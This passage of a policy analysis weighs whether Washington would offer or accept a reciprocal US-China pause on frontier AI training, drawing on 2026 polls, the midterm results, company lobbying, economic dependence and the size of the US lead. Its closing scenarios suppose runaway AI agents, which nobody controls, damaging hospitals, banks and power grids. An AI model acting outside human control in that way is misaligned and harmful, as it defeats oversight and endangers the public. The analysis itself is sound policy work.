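The draft would also let the head of the joint technical body tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. That speed is sensible in a fast-changing field, but American law does not adjust automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, as law that American courts could enforce. Unless Congress included a procedure for adopting new limits in the original statute, an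 American company could lawfully continue a training run that the United States had just promised China it would stop.

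## Which political conditions would let Washington offer or accept a reciprocal pause

The United States would not join a reciprocal pause unless its president wanted one, even with a clear law and good inspectors, and in December 2026 President Trump did not want one. He cannot run again, so voters can pressure him mainly through members of Congress and the people who hope to succeed him. Companies, the race with China and a serious accident could influence him more directly.

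### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll published by the newsletter Transformer in December wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

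Support for a complete stop depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also describes a public that wants to slow development but not stop it.

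Yet *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a Verasight survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, found that 67% favoured a temporary pause and 16% opposed it. The pause would cover systems that can outperform people at most tasks and last until stronger regulations were in place. Respondents could not choose a slowdown instead and were told that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have raised support. A president who proposed pacing could therefore expect about three-quarters of the public to agree or want something stricter. Support for a halt might range from under a third to two-thirds.

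These questions mostly don't specify what China would do. When pollsters mention falling behind, the results vary. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought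 the same of competing with China.

A pause that China joined would remove the fear of falling behind, but Americans would have to trust China to comply. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries rather than act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI.

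The 64% who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a reciprocal pause. Some would prefer it to a unilateral US pause, and others would reject it because they expect China to cheat. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking about a joint pause with and without inspections.

### How much voters care

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that changes few votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among the 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat, so the group had no reason to want AI to rank last.

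Other polls before the midterms also found that few people ranked AI as the top issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

An NBC exit poll that seems to contradict this asked a different kind of question. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters can call any number of issues important when a pollster asks about each one directly, but they can name only one as their top issue. NBC's question also covered data centres, which many voters dislike because of their electricity bills. A voter angry about those bills may have no view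 on whether to negotiate with Beijing.

A small group of voters who care intensely about an issue can still matter. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of political committees for AI safety, described politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have swung elections without being among most voters' top five issues. No such group had formed around a deal with China by December 2026. Voters would probably have accepted a president's decision to slow AI down, but few would have punished a president who refused.

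### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next morning, with some races uncalled, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

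With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim expected those votes to be easier to win than before, because the defeat would embolden Republicans to oppose Trump. He predicted that Congress would pass a law within the first few months of 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thought Trump might even sign it, since Trump hates losing and might blame the advisers who had steered him.

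If Trump vetoed the law instead, overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even on Hashim's most generous count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim was predicting rules for releasing models, which would be far less restrictive than a pause.

Congress also cannot negotiate with China. It can fund verification research, question officials and give the president the power to limit training, but the president decides whether to make Beijing an offer. The new majority therefore makes Washington more likely to be able to carry out a pause, but does not make Trump more likely to want one.

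Both parties are divided over AI. Gage distinguishes Democrats and their allies who fear a catastrophe from "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI. A populist might readily vote to stop a data centre but see little point in a treaty that leaves the same companies in charge. Among Republicans, Trump's allies in the technology industry want fast development, while many of his voters have turned against data centres. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who cosponsored the kill-switch bill, argued in December that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, which would rule out most pauses.

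Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A candidate from either party could still win voters' trust on the issue.

### The likely candidates of 2028

Lehane (2026), in *2028*, predicts that AI will be the top issue of the next presidential election. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and the company hopes to help write AI policy, so a forecast that everyone must have one suits its interests. But Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters do consider it essential or important for the candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

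The potential candidates include Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, former Vice President Kamala Harris, California Governor Gavin Newsom and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. None appears to have endorsed a reciprocal pause by early December 2026, and their records are only weak evidence of whether they would support one.

Vance has moved furthest, from dismissing safety worries in 2025 to wanting to "regulate smartly" in September 2026. Rubio signed the 2025 plan to win the AI race. Newsom signed California's SB 53 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, which suggests he will accept disclosure more readily than limits. Harris served in an administration that chose reporting over a pause. Ossoff showed interest in licences at the 2023 Senate hearing but did not propose a halt.

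A Republican president might find it easier than a Democrat to make a deal with Beijing. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 missile agreement with Moscow, and few people could accuse him, a lifelong anticommunist, of being soft on the Soviet Union. A Democrat who proposed a joint pause would immediately be accused of being soft on China, which most Americans expect to cheat.

### Companies for and against

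If the companies that would lose most from a limit ask for one, a president has less reason to fear their opposition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported pacing in 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools for pacing and decide when to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

But none of the three had stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, complained that Dario Amodei had proposed pacing but seemed unwilling to begin alone: "You should lead." The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, but admitted that "unilateral pauses can't hold for long". A company that gave up revenue for even two months would show Trump that it was sincere better than any essay could. It would also lose ground to its rivals, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic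 had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion.

Nvidia is the most important opponent of a pause because the president listens to its head, Jensen Huang. In July Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued separately that spreading powerful AI widely protects people from a few companies and governments that might otherwise control it. A government-enforced pause would involve much of the central control he fears.

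Huang's influence in Congress was falling by December. Members of both parties attacked him at hearings over whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known of any diversion. The affair may weaken Huang, the leading opponent of a slowdown, but it also gives Congress another reason to distrust China, so it could easily hurt the chances of a reciprocal pause more than it helps them.

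### What the campaign money bought

The companies and their staff also spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Those that oppose most regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that favour safety rules or want to punish the industry's allies spent $44.4 million.

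The largest network on the first side, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement on pacing while its president helped pay for a campaign against regulation, so a White House official could reasonably wonder which position the company would defend if a limit were about to become law.

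Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. That matters for a pause because any law needs Republican votes, and the network had hoped to elect Republicans who would supply them.

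It is hard to tell what the money achieved in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Two populist committees opposed 11 candidates and all 11 lost, but most were Republicans, and Gage warns against reading much into the result. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives another widely cited count, in which $74.7 million went to the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million to the winning side. That count combines AI and cryptocurrency committees, so it is poor evidence about AI alone.

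The elections probably made members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money, as Hashim argues, but they did not create a lobby for a pause. Public First wants binding rules for frontier laboratories, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million to spend on the 2028 elections.

### An economy that relies on AI investment

A president who stopped frontier training would also interfere with one of the main sources of American growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, a figure the government revised upward partly because of business investment in AI, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds up the future spending commitments of five large companies, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years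 and some unrelated items.

Data centres could keep serving customers during a pause, so this investment would keep some of its value. But investors have paid for much of it because they expect better models. A two-month pause with a firm end date might cause little damage, while one with no end date could make share prices fall sharply and lower the president's approval as a result.

Chinese participation would protect the American position in the race but would not reduce this cost. An investor in a half-empty data centre loses the same amount whether or not Chinese data centres are also half-empty. Economic dependence, which was growing in December 2026, is therefore an obstacle to both unilateral and reciprocal pauses.

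Voters had meanwhile begun to restrict data-centre construction themselves. Gage reports that they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity. If that happened, the United States would lose some of its future computing power without getting anything from China in return. A president who expected this might prefer to bargain with Beijing first, while he could still offer to limit that growth in exchange for Chinese concessions.

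### The size of the American lead

In June 2026 David Sacks estimated that the United States led China by six to nine months and warned that the country could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that performed at roughly frontier level.

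Later estimates based on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, vary by the skill tested. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best downloadable model, a successor to Kimi K3, was about three months behind the best public American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a longer gap for cybersecurity. Neither figure covers models that laboratories have not released. More than a third of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said China was ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

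Amodei thinks a large lead makes a slowdown feasible, while Trump treats a lead as a reason to keep going. Both mainly have in mind a slowdown by the United States or its allies, and the reasoning changes if China also stops.

A joint pause would freeze the gap between American and Chinese AI capabilities. If the American lead is large and growing, Washington would give up future gains and Beijing would be accepting second place. A pause is easier for both to accept when the lead is small and shrinking, because it protects what remains of the lead and gives China less reason to object. A deal is therefore most likely when the United States is slightly ahead and both governments fear they could lose.

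A small lead makes cheating more dangerous, though. Suppose China secretly keeps training and closes the gap by one month each month. If inspectors need four months to notice, a three-month American lead is gone before Washington can respond, while a nine-month lead has shrunk to five months. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up is more reassuring, but Washington would still want confidence that it could detect cheating before China could benefit from it.

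By Raschka's figure, the US lead in December 2026 was small enough to give Washington a reason to bargain, but it also left little room for weak verification. The president did not publicly accept that the lead was small.

### What another shock would do

Garekar judged in September that neither serious safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident. The events of 2026 partly support this, because policy changed soon after nearly every scare.

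Each time, however, the government chose a measure that addressed the specific danger. After Mythos it arranged tests of cyber skills, after a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards it forced models offline, and after the Hugging Face break-in it asked for auditors. A worse incident of the same kind would probably lead to longer release blocks, and perhaps a domestic halt at the company responsible, before it led Washington to offer China a reciprocal pause.

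Kimi K3 was a different kind of shock because it showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier and give its model away. Within weeks, even Amodei was calling for tighter controls on chips and on copying American models. Sputnik had a similar effect in 1957. Americans saw the Soviet satellite as proof that they were falling behind, and Congress created NASA the next year.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, moved Washington and Moscow toward agreement. It frightened both governments with the same danger, and the hotline and the test ban followed within ten months. The two sides could build on test-ban talks that had begun well before the crisis.

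The cause of an AI disaster may therefore matter more than its size. If a runaway American model damaged hospitals in the United States and China, and both governments believed this was the cause, each would have a reason to stop. If a Chinese model did the damage, or if Washington suspected a deliberate attack, Congress would be more likely to fund faster AI development. No incident by December 2026 had been bad enough to test this. The two governments had a channel for reporting incidents, but no draft pause agreement ready to use.

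### Offering a pause and accepting one

To offer a pause, a president has to believe that the danger justifies a real sacrifice and be able to promise that American companies will comply. He also has to propose terms first, which exposes him to the charge of weakness if Beijing refuses. A refusal would do him little political harm if he made the offer privately through the existing dialogue.

The president would not need to be as frightened to accept a Chinese offer as he would to make one himself. He would only have to prefer the deal to the consequences of rejecting it, and a public refusal could be awkward when 64% of Americans are worried about the speed of AI development. Distrust of China would be the greater obstacle. Trump has already suggested that a Chinese scheme lies behind calls for a slowdown, and many in Congress would see a Chinese proposal as an attempt to catch up. Beijing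 would probably also ask the US to relax its chip controls, which both Republicans and Democrats support.

Trump seems somewhat more likely to accept a reciprocal pause than to offer one. He likes deals he can present as his own victories, and he could describe a Chinese halt as proof that China had conceded the race. He could hardly offer a pause without first admitting that the warnings he called a hoax were serious. But as of December 2026, China had not publicly proposed a reciprocal pause for him to accept.

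### Three ways it could happen

The quickest path to a reciprocal pause would begin with an accident in which AI agents that nobody controls damage banks or power grids in both countries. The two governments would use their incident channel to establish that neither ordered an attack. Trump would then ask the companies to suspend frontier training for 60 days, and Xi would announce the same. Several American companies have already asked for a slowdown, so most might comply before any court could rule, and Congress would have two months to pass a law. The weakest step is the first conversation between the governments, because investigators may need weeks to trace an attack by AI agents, and officials who have to act sooner will be inclined to suspect the other government.

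Congress could prepare a pause without waiting for an accident. It could add a clause to a bill like the SAFE AI Act that halts training once the president certifies that China has stopped. Legislators could defend this to voters who worry about China, because the United States would never stop alone, and Beijing would know that an American promise had force. Trump could veto the bill, however. Even if he signed it, he could refuse to certify that China had stopped, so the clause might have no effect until he left office.

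In the third path, a candidate from either party campaigns on a joint slowdown with inspections, wins the 2028 election, and makes Beijing an offer after taking office in January 2029. That president would have a mandate, and negotiators could have spent two years preparing the technical terms. But if Amodei's September warning is even roughly right, by 2029 the technology may already have passed the level at which a pause was meant to stop it.
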